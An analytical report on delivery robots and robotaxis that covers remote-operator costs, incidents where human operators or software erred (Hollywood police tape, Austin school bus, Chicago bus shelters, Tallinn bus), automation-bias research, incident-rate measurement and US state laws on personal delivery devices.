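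| Serve, under 1 in 500 (January 2024) | Deliveries that needed an employee on site | All remote help |

Zach Rash, Coco's chief executive, told Asplund that as the software improves, he wants to give each operator 10 robots at a time without any material delay to their deliveries. To meet that target, the software would have to finish a trip at least as fast as a remote driver could, 99.9% of the time. Rash didn't say how many robots each operator was handling when he spoke.

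He justifies such a high standard by saying that one stalled robot could delay all the operator's other orders by five minutes. But it delays only the robots that also need the operator during those five minutes. If each of the nine others calls once every 20 minutes on average, the chance that at least one calls in that time is 89%. If each calls once every 200 minutes, the chance is 20%. Ten robots per operator is therefore realistic only if the robots rarely call.

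Delays are expensive even when nobody is in danger. In the same interview, Rash's colleague Daniel Singer points out that if Coco made a $1 profit on each of 100 orders, refunding two $50 meals that arrived cold or late would cancel the whole profit.

### What supervision costs

Rash says that remote operators' pay makes up most of the variable cost of a trip. Kim and colleagues' CostNav puts a monetary value on driving performance in simulated popcorn deliveries, but the costs it reports for each run don't include remote help. They cover electricity, refunds, injuries, property damage and repairs, even though the inputs include four robots per operator and a wage of $24 an hour.

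Their inputs allow an estimate of the operator's cost per delivery. They assume an average delivery time of 22 minutes, so at $24 an hour, an operator who watches four robots throughout their deliveries costs $24 × 22/60 ÷ 4 = $2.20 per delivery, compared with the benchmark's delivery fee of $3.49.

| Robots per operator | Operator's wage per delivery | Share of the $3.49 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.80 | 252% |
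| 4 | $2.20 | 63% |
| 10 | $0.88 | 25% |
| 21 | $0.42 | 12% |

Physical rescues cost much less per delivery. If 1 delivery in 500 needs a rescue, and each rescue takes an employee an hour at the same wage, the labour adds about 5 cents per delivery, plus the cost of the van.

The benchmark's $24 is the average American wage for a fleet administrator, which may not match what remote operators earn. Kim and colleagues also list as an input a remote assistance rate of 80% of deliveries, citing a Serve filing. In the passage they reproduce, Serve says that its robots can navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously, which does not support that assistance rate.

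The table also assumes that each operator always has a full set of robots making deliveries. If four robots share one operator for a 12-hour day and each makes ten deliveries, roughly Avride's average, the operator's wage comes to $7.20 per delivery. Coco's software can lower this cost by switching operators with spare time to other orders, including orders in another country.

Serve's accounts suggest that the ratio has to rise well above the old four robots per operator. In the last quarter of 2025 its fleet earned $648,000, and its robots were available for 6,676 hours on an average day. That is about $1.06 per robot-hour, down from $1.24 in the previous quarter because Serve's fleet grew faster than its revenue. If operators earned $24 an hour, each would have had to look after about 23 available robots for the fleet's revenue to cover their wages alone. At the old ratio, those wages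 would have come to $3.7 million for the quarter.

This overstates Serve's cost, because the ratio of four robots per operator applied to moving robots, and a parked robot needs little attention. Serve may also have raised the ratio since then. Even so, a company with these revenues has a strong incentive to give each operator more robots, whether or not the software is ready.

### Who does the work, and where

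Some of the people who keep the robots moving work outside the control room. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent over 120 hours over two weeks watching delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. Both districts were state-supported test areas. One was a business centre, and the other was a mix of homes and shops with more than 20 robots. The researchers walked alongside the robots and took notes. They also interviewed the robots' field operators and the owners and staff of 15 businesses, and had over 30 informal conversations with couriers, cleaners, residents and others who regularly met the robots.

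Field operators followed the robots, which seemed to be driving alone. The operators wore casual clothes and face masks to blend in, and carried smartphones and controllers to change a robot's route or speed or fix a fault. When a robot reached a customer, the operators hid in a nearby building and came out only if the customer couldn't get the food. In the morning they drove the robots manually to their waiting places. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy", because the hidden work makes the robots look more self-sufficient than they are.

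A worker who follows a single robot has a fan-out of one, however capable the software is. If the company counted only calls to a remote control room, its intervention rate would exclude the worker's help.

The study doesn't show how common the practice is, because Cheon and Shin describe what they saw and heard but don't count how often the workers stepped in. One building manager told them he knew it was a test day when he saw a young man following a robot, which suggests that the robots sometimes went out without a follower. Companies running ordinary commercial services may also have less reason to stage anything than those running a public showcase.

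Restaurant staff had new work too. A café owner said that delivery riders come in to pick up orders, but she had to take robot orders outside and load them herself. When an order didn't fit, staff used an "SOS" function in the app to call another robot and split the order between them. If they were slow to open the lid, the app kept beeping and then somebody phoned. Some shops stopped accepting robot orders at busy times.

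Passers-by also help robots without being paid. Smith mentions that people help Starship's robots when they need it, and one shopkeeper told Cheon and Shin that when a parked bicycle blocks a robot, it "just waits until someone moves it". If a pedestrian moves the bicycle before the robot calls an operator, the robot may complete the trip without a recorded intervention. The same robot can therefore appear more independent in a neighbourhood where people are more willing to help.

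Remote operators can work far from the robots, even in another country. Rash says Coco switches operators between countries, so at least some of them handle robots abroad. He doesn't say where Coco employs them or what it pays them, so his remark isn't evidence that the company has moved the work to countries with lower wages.

Hiring distant operators at lower wages could save a lot of money. At a hypothetical wage of $6 an hour, an operator looking after four robots would cost 55 cents per 22-minute delivery. An operator earning $24 an hour would have to look after 16 robots to match that. A company could spend some of the saving on more operators so that robots wait less for help, though a longer data link adds delay and the operators may know less about local signs and traffic. An outsider who knew only that the cost of remote help had fallen by three quarters couldn't tell whether the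 robots needed less help or the operators earned less.

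## When does a human operator make the robot safer, and when not?

With more operators on duty, a robot gets its answer sooner, but a quick answer can still be wrong.

### Police tape in Hollywood

On the morning of 13 September 2022, police responding to a suspected shooting at Hollywood High School in Los Angeles had taped off the area. A Serve robot that had just finished a delivery reached a nearby street corner, went under the tape and rolled past a group of officers. William Gude, who runs the police-watchdog account Film the Police LA, filmed it, and the video drew more than 650,000 views on Twitter that week.

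Serve said that a person had decided to drive the robot past the tape. At the time, the company required an operator to monitor and assist its robots at every junction, and to take over when an obstacle had held a robot up for 30 seconds, according to TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have* (2022). An operator therefore took control as the robot approached the corner, and paused at the tape. The operator drove on after bystanders lifted the tape and apparently waved the robot through.

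Gude remembered the robot as less hesitant. In Gizmodo's *Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*, he said it kept trying to get round the tape until a cameraman lifted the tape. No police officer gave permission in either account. A Serve spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's procedure was to reroute and not cross barrier tape, but that the supervisor believed someone was waving the robot through. The operator broke a written rule because someone without the authority to suspend it had let the robot through.

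Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, told TechCrunch that the robot would never have crossed the tape on its own and that it "did the right thing; it stopped". But by the company's account the operator was already in control, so the operator presumably stopped it. The software might well have stopped at the tape without an operator, but the incident didn't test that.

In the AI Incident Database's entry *Delivery Robot Rolled Through Crime Scene*, an automatic classifier lists a human as the main cause but puts the incident in the category for AI systems that lack capability or robustness. Both labels are reasonable, because in the system Serve built, one person misreading a gesture was enough to send the robot through a police cordon.

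### A wrong "No" in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way stopped. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an automated taxi that asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

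The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause and did not explain the agent's answer. The video may have been poor, or the stream of passing cars may have misled the agent. Five human drivers who saw the bus directly also passed it.

The agent's mistake was only part of Waymo's problem with school buses. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 cars over a software defect that could make them pass a bus after slowing or stopping. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began to examine on 9 November 2026 whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The article gives no count of the violations that involved a remote agent, so it can't show whether removing the agents would have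 helped.

In Austin and, if Serve's account is right, in Hollywood, a person's decision set a stationary vehicle moving. An operator can do little to make a robot safer when it is already waiting in a good place. Sending it on gets the food delivered but may cause an accident if the operator is wrong.

Operators improve safety when the robot would otherwise have kept going into a hazard, such as wet cement that an operator spots on the video. They also improve it when waiting is dangerous, as on a railway crossing. They help indirectly too, because a robot that waits forever earns nothing, so a company without operators would be tempted to let its robots proceed when the software is uncertain.

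### The ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how engineers automate what they can and leave a person the tasks that are too hard to automate. As the automation improves, these tasks become rarer, so the person has less practice when one comes up. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, but her argument applies to anyone who supervises a machine that usually works.

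A remote operator first has to stay alert while watching a robot drive without trouble along an empty pavement. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published an experiment on a similar task. People watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and their accuracy didn't recover after that.

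Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, puts its remote assistants on 12-hour shifts with breaks, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), its reply to the US senator Edward Markey. Markey's office published the reply with letters from other companies. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, wrote in its letter that its assistants get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Mackworth's volunteers had become worse long before 75 minutes were up. The comparison is unfair to Aurora, though, because its assistants respond to requests from the lorries and don't have to keep watching for trouble.

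Waymo's agents also don't monitor cars continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. This avoids the boredom felt by the people who watched Mackworth's dial, but an agent who is called in hasn't seen what led up to the situation. Continuous monitoring would give agents that context but make them bored, so neither arrangement solves both problems.

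Skills fade too, though unevenly. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This suggests that remote operators need practice at working out what is going on in a strange scene, as well as occasional practice with the joystick.

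Operators are increasingly left with the strange scenes. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey in its letter that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped cars past unusual static obstacles. The software has since become better at changing lanes and avoiding things, and the share has fallen to about 6%. This is progress, as Motional says, but its agents now get less practice on what were probably among the easier calls.

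### How an operator can be right 97% of the time and still not help much

An operator may also simply agree with the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulation. Everyone had reliable gauges, and half of the students also had an automated aid that told them when to act. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it noticed the event only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, the students did it anyway about 65% of the time.

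The students weren't trained operators, and assisting a delivery robot differs from working in a cockpit, but some remote-assistance systems could lead to the same error. According to Motional's letter, the company's cars send the agent a proposed plan with each request, and the agent can approve it or suggest another.

Suppose a delivery robot proposes a plan for the operator to approve on 900 calls, and the plan is right on 855 of them (95%). The operator approves all the good plans but also approves 65% of the 45 bad ones, or about 29. In the company's records, the operator would be right on almost 97% of calls. Someone who pressed "approve" every time without looking at the screen would be right on 95%.

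So the overall figure is a very poor measure of what the operator contributes. The company should measure how often operators reject bad plans, here about one time in three. To do this, it can occasionally put a recorded scene with a faulty plan into the queue, as airport security staff do with images of fake weapons. It could also hide the robot's plan until the operator has chosen one, which takes longer but prevents the operator from just agreeing with it.

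### A thousand hard scenes

Even an excellent operator can help only if the robot calls. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 hard scenes. The robots recognise 900 of them as hard and ask for help, and the operators answer correctly in 97% of those cases. The operators get 27 scenes wrong and the robots fail in the 100 they didn't recognise, for a total of 127 failures.

If r is the share of scenes that the robots recognise, and q the share of calls that operators get right, the number of failures in N scenes is

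N(1 − rq) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.97) = 127

The table shows what different improvements would do.

| Change | Robot never called | Operator wrong | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 27 | 127 |
| Operators make half as many errors | 100 | 13.5 | 113.5 |
| Operators never make errors | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Robots recognise 950 scenes | 50 | 28.5 | 78.5 |
| Robots recognise 950, but operators are right in only 92% | 50 | 76 | 126 |
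| Robots get through 60 of the unrecognised scenes safely | 40 | 27 | 67 |

Halving the number of scenes that robots fail to recognise prevents more failures than making the operators perfect, because recognition has more room for improvement. One more percentage point of recognition prevents 9.7 failures, almost the same as the 9 prevented by one more point of operator accuracy. If a fleet recognised 99% of hard scenes but its operators were right in only 90%, the company should start by improving operator accuracy.

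The fifth row shows how a better detector can lead to more failures. The obvious way to catch more hard scenes is to lower the threshold for calling the operator, but this also produces more false alarms. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If extra false alarms made operators less careful in this way and their accuracy fell below about 92%, the company would have more failures than before.

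The greatest gain in the table comes from the last row, which doesn't involve the operator. The example assumes that every unrecognised scene ends in harm, but a robot that stops in front of a baby goat has done no harm. An emergency brake and a low speed near people can turn many of the 100 silent failures into delays.

These figures are invented, and outsiders can't replace them with real ones. Markey (2026) complained to NHTSA that the driverless-car companies had refused to disclose how often their remote operators intervene. Even if the companies had disclosed this, they could count only the calls for help. To find scenes where a robot should have called but didn't, someone would have to review trips on which nothing seemed to happen.

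### What Serve's brake can overrule

After the Hollywood incident, Kashani concluded that "people make a lot of mistakes, and we need to rely more on AI". The company takes a milder position in its annual report, warning against relying mainly on human oversight and describing the brake that can override a supervisor.

The case for letting the robot override the operator is convincing for collisions, because the robot measures distances directly and brakes sooner than an operator watching delayed video. If the operator steers towards a lamp post, the robot should stop. Serve Robotics says its layered design significantly reduces the likelihood of collisions, including when a supervisor is in control, but gives no figures for how often the brake has overridden a supervisor or how often it was right to do so.

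The brake would not have prevented the incident in Hollywood. Once the tape was lifted, the path was clear and the robot could pass the officers without touching anyone, so lidar would not have detected any physical danger. Serve would have needed a different check to stop the robot, such as a written rule against entering taped-off areas even when the operator commands it.

One incident is also not enough to support Kashani's larger claim that software makes fewer mistakes than people. To show that, the company would have to compare both on the same scenes. Comparing the software's ordinary driving with the operators' record would be unfair to the operators, because they get the scenes that the software couldn't handle.

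### The meaning of a lifted tape

When Serve launched its Level 4 robots in January 2022, Kashani said there would always be rare situations unfamiliar to robots, and that relying on people for those made sense for both safety and business, according to Alliance of CEOs. Serve still holds this view for high-consequence decisions.

This is compatible with the distrust of human oversight if the two apply to different decisions. People are poor at judging a 20-centimetre gap on a screen, but much better at working out what other people are doing and why. When somebody lifts a police tape, the pavement beyond it looks equally clear whether that person is an officer letting the robot through or a cameraman who finds it funny. Most adults know that the officer has the authority to do this and the cameraman doesn't.

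Software is improving at this but still makes mistakes that look odd to a person. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis to improve how they respond to police directing traffic by hand. One car had followed an officer's directions, and a collision occurred after something temporarily hid the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The article doesn't explain what the software did wrong. A human driver who lost sight of an officer behind a van would normally assume the officer was still there.

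The Hollywood case is awkward for this side because the operator failed at a task people are supposed to be good at. He or she recognised the wave but misjudged whether to act on it. The operator probably lacked information and time more than judgement, and may not have known about the reported shooting or seen who was holding the tape.

Most of the remedies Kashani listed for TechCrunch would supply that information. Police could send Serve the locations of incidents so that robots avoid them, and software could recognise officers, alert the operator and display the local law. He also wanted a rule for what to do when somebody waves a robot through a barricade. A good rule would be to wait and ask, because a robot on a pavement, unlike a driver in traffic, can stand still for five minutes while its operator telephones somebody. Scoring operators on how quickly they close calls will discourage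 them from waiting.

### When the robot and the operator disagree

The driverless-car companies that wrote to Markey mostly let the vehicle decide whether to follow a remote operator's suggestion. Aurora's lorries follow one only if they can find a safe way to. May Mobility's software can reject, change or delay a suggestion, and Nuro's overrides any input that could create a risk. Waymo's cars can reject a suggested route if, for example, a cyclist is about to enter it.

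The software's ability to reject an operator's advice protects only against advice it can recognise as bad. In Austin, the taxi sent the operator a question about the bus's signals because it was unsure whether they were on, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo's letter calls such questions a "helpful safety redundancy", since the car may send them even when it could confidently proceed. Whether they add safety depends on how the car combines the operator's answer with its own assessment.

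Suppose the software would wrongly pass 2% of stopped school buses, and a remote agent would wrongly clear the car to pass 3%. If the car follows the agent's answer, it wrongly passes 3%, which is worse than not asking. If it moves only when both agree that the way is clear, and their errors are independent, it wrongly passes 0.06%. Their errors won't be fully independent, because both rely on the same cameras, but requiring agreement can't produce more wrong passes than the software would alone.

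Requiring approval from both the software and the remote operator before the vehicle moves causes more unnecessary waiting. If each wrongly stops the vehicle in 5% of clear scenes, it will stand still in almost 10% of them. Waiting does little harm behind a school bus or on a wide pavement, so a sensible default for a delivery robot is to require both approvals before it moves.

The default fails when a false alarm keeps the robot stopped in a bad place. For example, a wet leaf might stick to an ultrasonic sensor while the robot is halfway across a road. The brake would treat the leaf as an obstacle and hold the robot there, even if the operator could see on the video that the way to the kerb was clear and a car was coming. Serve describes its brake without mentioning what a supervisor can do about this.

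Robotaxi companies differ in how much control they give remote operators. Motional's agents can't overrule the car, so if they can't resolve a problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send staff. Tesla lets its operators drive the car directly as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

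For the robot with the leaf, a slow override is clearly better than waiting for a van. At the invented rate of one near miss every ten minutes in the road, a five-minute wait carries a 39% risk of a near miss. At 2 mph, the robot covers the last 3.5 metres in about four seconds. Assuming a 5% chance that the obstacle is real, the override carries a 5% risk of hitting it, but with a thirtieth of the energy the robot has at 11 mph. On the pavement, the same wait carries only a 0.05% risk of a near miss, so the operator should send the van and not override the brake.

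An operator who is sure that an alarm is false may still be wrong. If an ultrasonic sensor had detected the glass of the bus shelter that a Coco operator drove into, the operator would have had every reason, judging by the picture, to dismiss the warning. The screen should therefore show which sensor raised the alarm and where the supposed obstacle is. The override should cancel only that one detection, for a metre or two at crawling speed, and the other sensors should still be able to stop the robot.

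Overrides also have to stay rare, because operators who dismiss the same false alarm every day will dismiss a real one too. If a dirty sensor is causing the false alarms, cleaning it does more for safety than adding another warning to the screen.

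## What does the accident record show?

In March 2026, two delivery robots broke bus shelter glass in Chicago within three days. Serve blamed its robot's sensors for the first crash, and Coco partly blamed a remote operator for the second.

Chicago's City Council approved a pilot programme for delivery robots in 2022. Coco started there in late 2024 and Serve in September 2025, and by May 2026 they had about 100 robots in the city, according to GRASP Lab. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council extends it. Two city departments review monthly reports from both companies, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026).

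### Two broken bus shelters

Popular Science describes videos of Serve's robot driving almost halfway past the shelter, then suddenly veering into the glass. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had missed the glass. The missed glass explains why the robot didn't stop, but not why it turned. If the glass was missing from the robot's model of the street, its planner may have treated the shelter as open pavement and chosen a path through it, though Kashani didn't say so.

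Kashani also didn't say which three sensors missed the glass. Serve's robots have ultrasonic sensors, which should help because sound doesn't pass through glass. But a smooth pane can reflect sound away from a robot that approaches it at an angle. In the news story that GRASP Lab reposted, Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said that dirt and snow make glass easier to detect in winter, until rain washes it clean. A robot could therefore pass the same shelter safely in winter and fail to detect its glass after rain.

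In the Coco crash two days later, dull light made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and a remote operator decided to get round a post by going through the shelter. Coco vice president Carl Hansen said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction". The operator was a poor backup for the sensors because the glass was probably just as hard to see on the video.

Both companies responded with a rule about bus shelters. Serve programmed its robots to slow down near them. Coco told its operators never to drive a robot through a shelter, however clear the way looks, and gave them more training. Serve's rule works whenever the software identifies a nearby shelter, but Coco's works only if the operator notices the shelter and remembers the rule.

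### Does a person drive Coco's robots?

Reports differ on how much of the driving Coco's operators do in Chicago. In late 2025, CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* described a human "pilot" who can help guide the robot, and said that Serve's robots, unlike Coco's, routinely drove themselves. WBEZ Chicago wrote in March 2026 that a person always monitors Coco's robots. A month later, New Jersey 101.5's *Meet Coco* said that artificial intelligence kept Coco's Jersey City robots centred on the pavement and away from obstacles.

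These reports could all be correct. A person can monitor a robot that steers itself, and Coco may be running its older robots alongside Coco 2, which the company says doesn't rely on remote drivers. Hansen's account shows that an operator chose the path into the shelter, but not whether the operator was steering or had only drawn a route. Nobody outside Coco can therefore tell how much of its safety record in Chicago is due to its software and how much to its operators.

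### A robot jam in Lincoln Park

On 31 August 2026 a runner filmed several Coco robots blocking a pavement in Lincoln Park, Chicago, and the video went viral in early September. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco blamed a "sidewalk deployment error" that made the robots reroute at the same time as they left their station. The company said it cleared the robots within minutes and later fixed the routing.

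By this account, the cause was a deployment mistake combined with the routing software's response to it. Coco didn't explain the original mistake or say whether operators were controlling the robots. Tests on a single robot might never reveal such a fault, because each robot's new route may be fine if no other robot takes it.

### A thousand complaints

Josh Robertson, who lives on Chicago's North Side, started a petition to pause the pilot until the city releases safety data and holds a public hearing. People can also report incidents on the petition's website, which had received over 350 reports by 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), and more than 1,000 by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). Most often, people complained of obstruction, such as robots stopping in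 the middle of a pavement or crossing. Others reported collisions with pedestrians, pets and cyclists.

Coco and Serve told the city of only a "handful" of safety incidents across nearly 30,000 miles of pavement in 2025, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. If a handful means five, that is about one incident every 6,000 miles. The petition's 350 reports over the same distance would be about one every 86 miles, a rate roughly 70 times as high.

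Neither figure is a reliable accident rate. The companies report only what they count as a safety incident, which may exclude a robot that forces a wheelchair user to turn back. The petition attracts people already annoyed with the robots. Several people may report the same blocked pavement, and some reports may be exaggerated. The number of reports also depends on publicity, so a viral video could bring in hundreds of reports of old incidents even if the robots drive no differently.

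But many people never report an incident. After an Avride robot bumped into a woman from behind in Philadelphia in April 2026, she spent half a day making about ten phone calls to find someone who would take her complaint. Chicago made complaining easier in December 2025 by adding a delivery robot category to 311, its non-emergency service.

Viral videos are even less useful for estimating a rate, because people share videos of breaking glass much more readily than videos of a robot waiting in the wrong place. They also rarely post the thousands of uneventful trips needed for comparison.

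Alderman Daniel La Spata asked residents of Chicago's 1st Ward whether Coco and Serve should expand there. CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority* reports that he received more than 750 responses, and that nearly 84% strongly disagreed with the robots sharing the pavements. Futurism reported about 500 responses, perhaps from an earlier count. La Spata blocked the expansion but let Coco stay in the part of the ward it already served. Respondents chose to take part, so the 84% may not represent the whole ward, and the survey didn't measure how often robots hurt people.

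### Reported injuries

A man from Lincoln Park told the Chicago Tribune that he tripped over a Serve robot in autumn 2025 while trying to catch a bus, and needed stitches. Serve said he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although it later processed a claim for him. CBS News interviewed a man who needed stitches after he stumbled over a robot that autumn and cut his eyelid on its flag. The two reports may be about the same person, so an injury count based on news reports could easily include him twice.

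An Avride delivery robot bumped into a woman in Philadelphia, leaving her with a scratch. She said it came at her once or twice more after the first bump. Avride called it "minor contact" during a turn the robot had already begun, but didn't say why the robot failed to detect her or whether an operator was involved.

A cyclist in Jersey City says he suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone on 22 October 2025, when an Avride robot suddenly crossed his path and he flew over the handlebars. 이 (2026), in *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고*, a South Korean news report that draws on NBC and NJ.com, adds that bystanders stopped the robot from leaving. The cyclist plans to sue. Avride confirmed that an incident occurred but declined to give details because of the legal proceedings, so the cause is unknown. A woman in Arizona is already suing Starship, alleging that a robot struck her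 repeatedly, according to Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*.

Another cyclist suffered a concussion in a collision with a delivery robot in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod around the start of August 2026. According to Mail.ru's *Стали известны подробности ДТП с роботом‑курьером в Нижнем Новгороде*, the technology company Yandex said its robot had been moving at minimum speed and had stopped several metres short of the potential collision. If so, the cyclist must have ridden into a stationary robot.

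The accident with the most reported injuries happened in Tallinn on the evening of 26 October 2026. A Starship robot making a delivery for Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and the bus hit the robot. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) later changed this to "at least nine". The driver offered to call an ambulance, but none of the passengers asked for one. One passenger later complained about their health.

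Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the robot. According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, the pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from the robot's position, and its light sensor wasn't working properly. By this account, the software made the wrong decision, partly because of a hardware fault.

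Nobody was there to correct the robot, because Starship doesn't have a person monitoring every robot all the time. Aaviksoo said that constant monitoring would be neither physically possible nor economically sustainable with several thousand robots. A robot that misreads a red light as green also detects no problem that would make it call for help.

### "Without a single serious incident"

After the shelter crash, Serve said its robots had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident", according to CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*. Serve didn't define "serious", but it evidently excludes the broken shelter and the man who needed stitches, both of which another company might count.

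Even if the claim is true, it may not show that serious incidents would be rare in a large fleet. Suppose it covers 300,000 deliveries without a serious incident. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit is then 1 serious incident per 100,000 deliveries. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 deliveries a day could still have one every ten days on average.

Coco made the narrower claim that its shelter crash was the first time in over a million miles that one of its robots had "collided with a structure like this". A train had destroyed a Coco robot in Miami two months earlier, and another had been recovered from a Chicago canal the previous July. Neither incident contradicts the claim, because neither robot hit a structure like a bus shelter.

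Avride says on its website that its robots never collide with people or obstacles, according to the South Korean report. The company contradicted this when it admitted to "minor contact" in Philadelphia. It told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it has no public data on incidents or complaints in the cities where it operates.

After the Tallinn accident, Starship also said that its robots had made 11 million deliveries, covered 24 million kilometres and successfully passed that crossing more than 4,000 times, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026). But the successful crossings may include some where a robot crossed on red when no bus was coming. To find out how often the robots misread the signal, Starship would have to check recordings of the uneventful crossings too.

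Kashani also argues that the robots make Chicago safer overall, because each robot trip replaces a car trip. He may be right, since cars are much heavier and faster. To show this, Serve would need injury rates for both robot and car deliveries, and evidence that the meals would otherwise have gone by car rather than by bicycle.

### What would make a usable rate?

An incident rate divides the number of incidents by how much the robots drove, so calculating one first requires defining an incident. A definition that covers only people hit by a robot leaves out everyone who fell on the bus in Tallinn. One that covers only moving robots leaves out the cyclist in Nizhny Novgorod if Yandex is right that its robot was stationary, and the man who tripped in Chicago if that robot was stationary too. A company could avoid this problem by publishing separate counts for injuries, contact without injury,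 damage and blocked pavements.

Distance is a sensible denominator for pavement incidents, and the number of crossings is a better one for road incidents. The number of deliveries is less suitable because trips vary in length. If two fleets each injure one person per million kilometres, but one averages 2 km per delivery and the other 4 km, the second will injure twice as many people per delivery.

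The company also has to record whether software or a person was in control. This record should cover about the last half-minute before an incident, because an operator may take over just before a crash that the software has made unavoidable. The company also needs to know how much of the total distance was driven by software and how much by operators. Ten crashes under remote driving would be alarming if operators drove 1% of the distance, but less so if they drove all of it.

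| Needed for a rate | Public so far | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Phrases such as "serious incident" | What each company counts |
| Incidents | A "handful" in Chicago in 2025, and single cases in the news | Complete counts by type |
| Distance or crossings | Nearly 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025; 24 million km and about 200 million crossings for Starship | Totals for the same places and dates as the incidents |
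| Control | Company accounts of a few crashes | Who was in control in each incident, and over what share of the distance |

Chicago could fill many of these gaps by publishing the companies' monthly reports, if they contain such details. Any estimate of the incident rate would still be imprecise at first. Even if the city confirmed five incidents in 30,000 miles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 2,600 miles to one per 18,500.

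Researchers can get results sooner by filming a pavement and measuring near misses. A common measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one person or vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a robot clears a cycle path when a cyclist is 5 metres away and riding at 5 metres per second, the gap is one second. The camera also records harmless encounters, so researchers can calculate what share of all encounters had a gap that short.

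In 2023 Steven Gehrke and colleagues published a study of how delivery robots interact with pedestrians and cyclists, based on video from Northern Arizona University's campus. The results may not apply to a crowded Chicago street. A similar study there would need cameras at several kinds of places, including bus stops and narrow pavements. Researchers would also have to check whether places with more near misses have more injuries.

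## What does the law require of the operator and of learned software?

Robot companies in Chicago's pilot programme send the city monthly reports. Iowa allows delivery robots statewide and requires no reports. The Iowa Legislature's *Personal Delivery Devices*, a chapter of the state code, relies instead on a person who can take control of the robot.

### A person who could take over

A company may run a robot in Iowa only if one of its agents, usually an employee, can monitor the robot and take physical control of it remotely. An agent must also monitor or control the robot whenever it is running. The chapter doesn't define monitoring, so the term arguably covers someone who waits for alerts from 200 robots, as well as someone who watches one robot's video all day.

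Other states use slightly different wording. The table compares Iowa's chapter with the Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator*, FindLaw's *Georgia Code Title 40. Motor Vehicles and Traffic § 40-6-327* (2024) and the 2024 statutes on the Florida Senate's website.

| State | What the person must do | Is it enough to be reachable? |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Be capable of monitoring or of taking control | Probably |
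| Iowa | Be capable of both, and monitor or control the robot while it runs | Only if waiting for alerts counts as monitoring |
| Georgia | Monitor, and be able to take control at any time | Only if waiting for alerts counts as monitoring |
| Florida | "Actively" control or monitor on pavements and crossings | Probably not |

Arizona's rule is the loosest because the word "or" in it, read literally, would let a company qualify with an employee who could see the robot's video but not steer it. Florida's is the strictest as written, but the monitoring that Coco describes didn't save its robot on the Miami railway crossing.

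Iowa also limits the robot's weight and speed. It may weigh up to 550 pounds (249 kg) without cargo, and may travel at up to 6 mph (10 km/h) on pavements and crossings and up to 20 mph on roads with a speed limit of 40 mph or less. DoorDash's Dot fits within these limits, but Serve's third-generation robot would have to stay well below its top speed when on a pavement.

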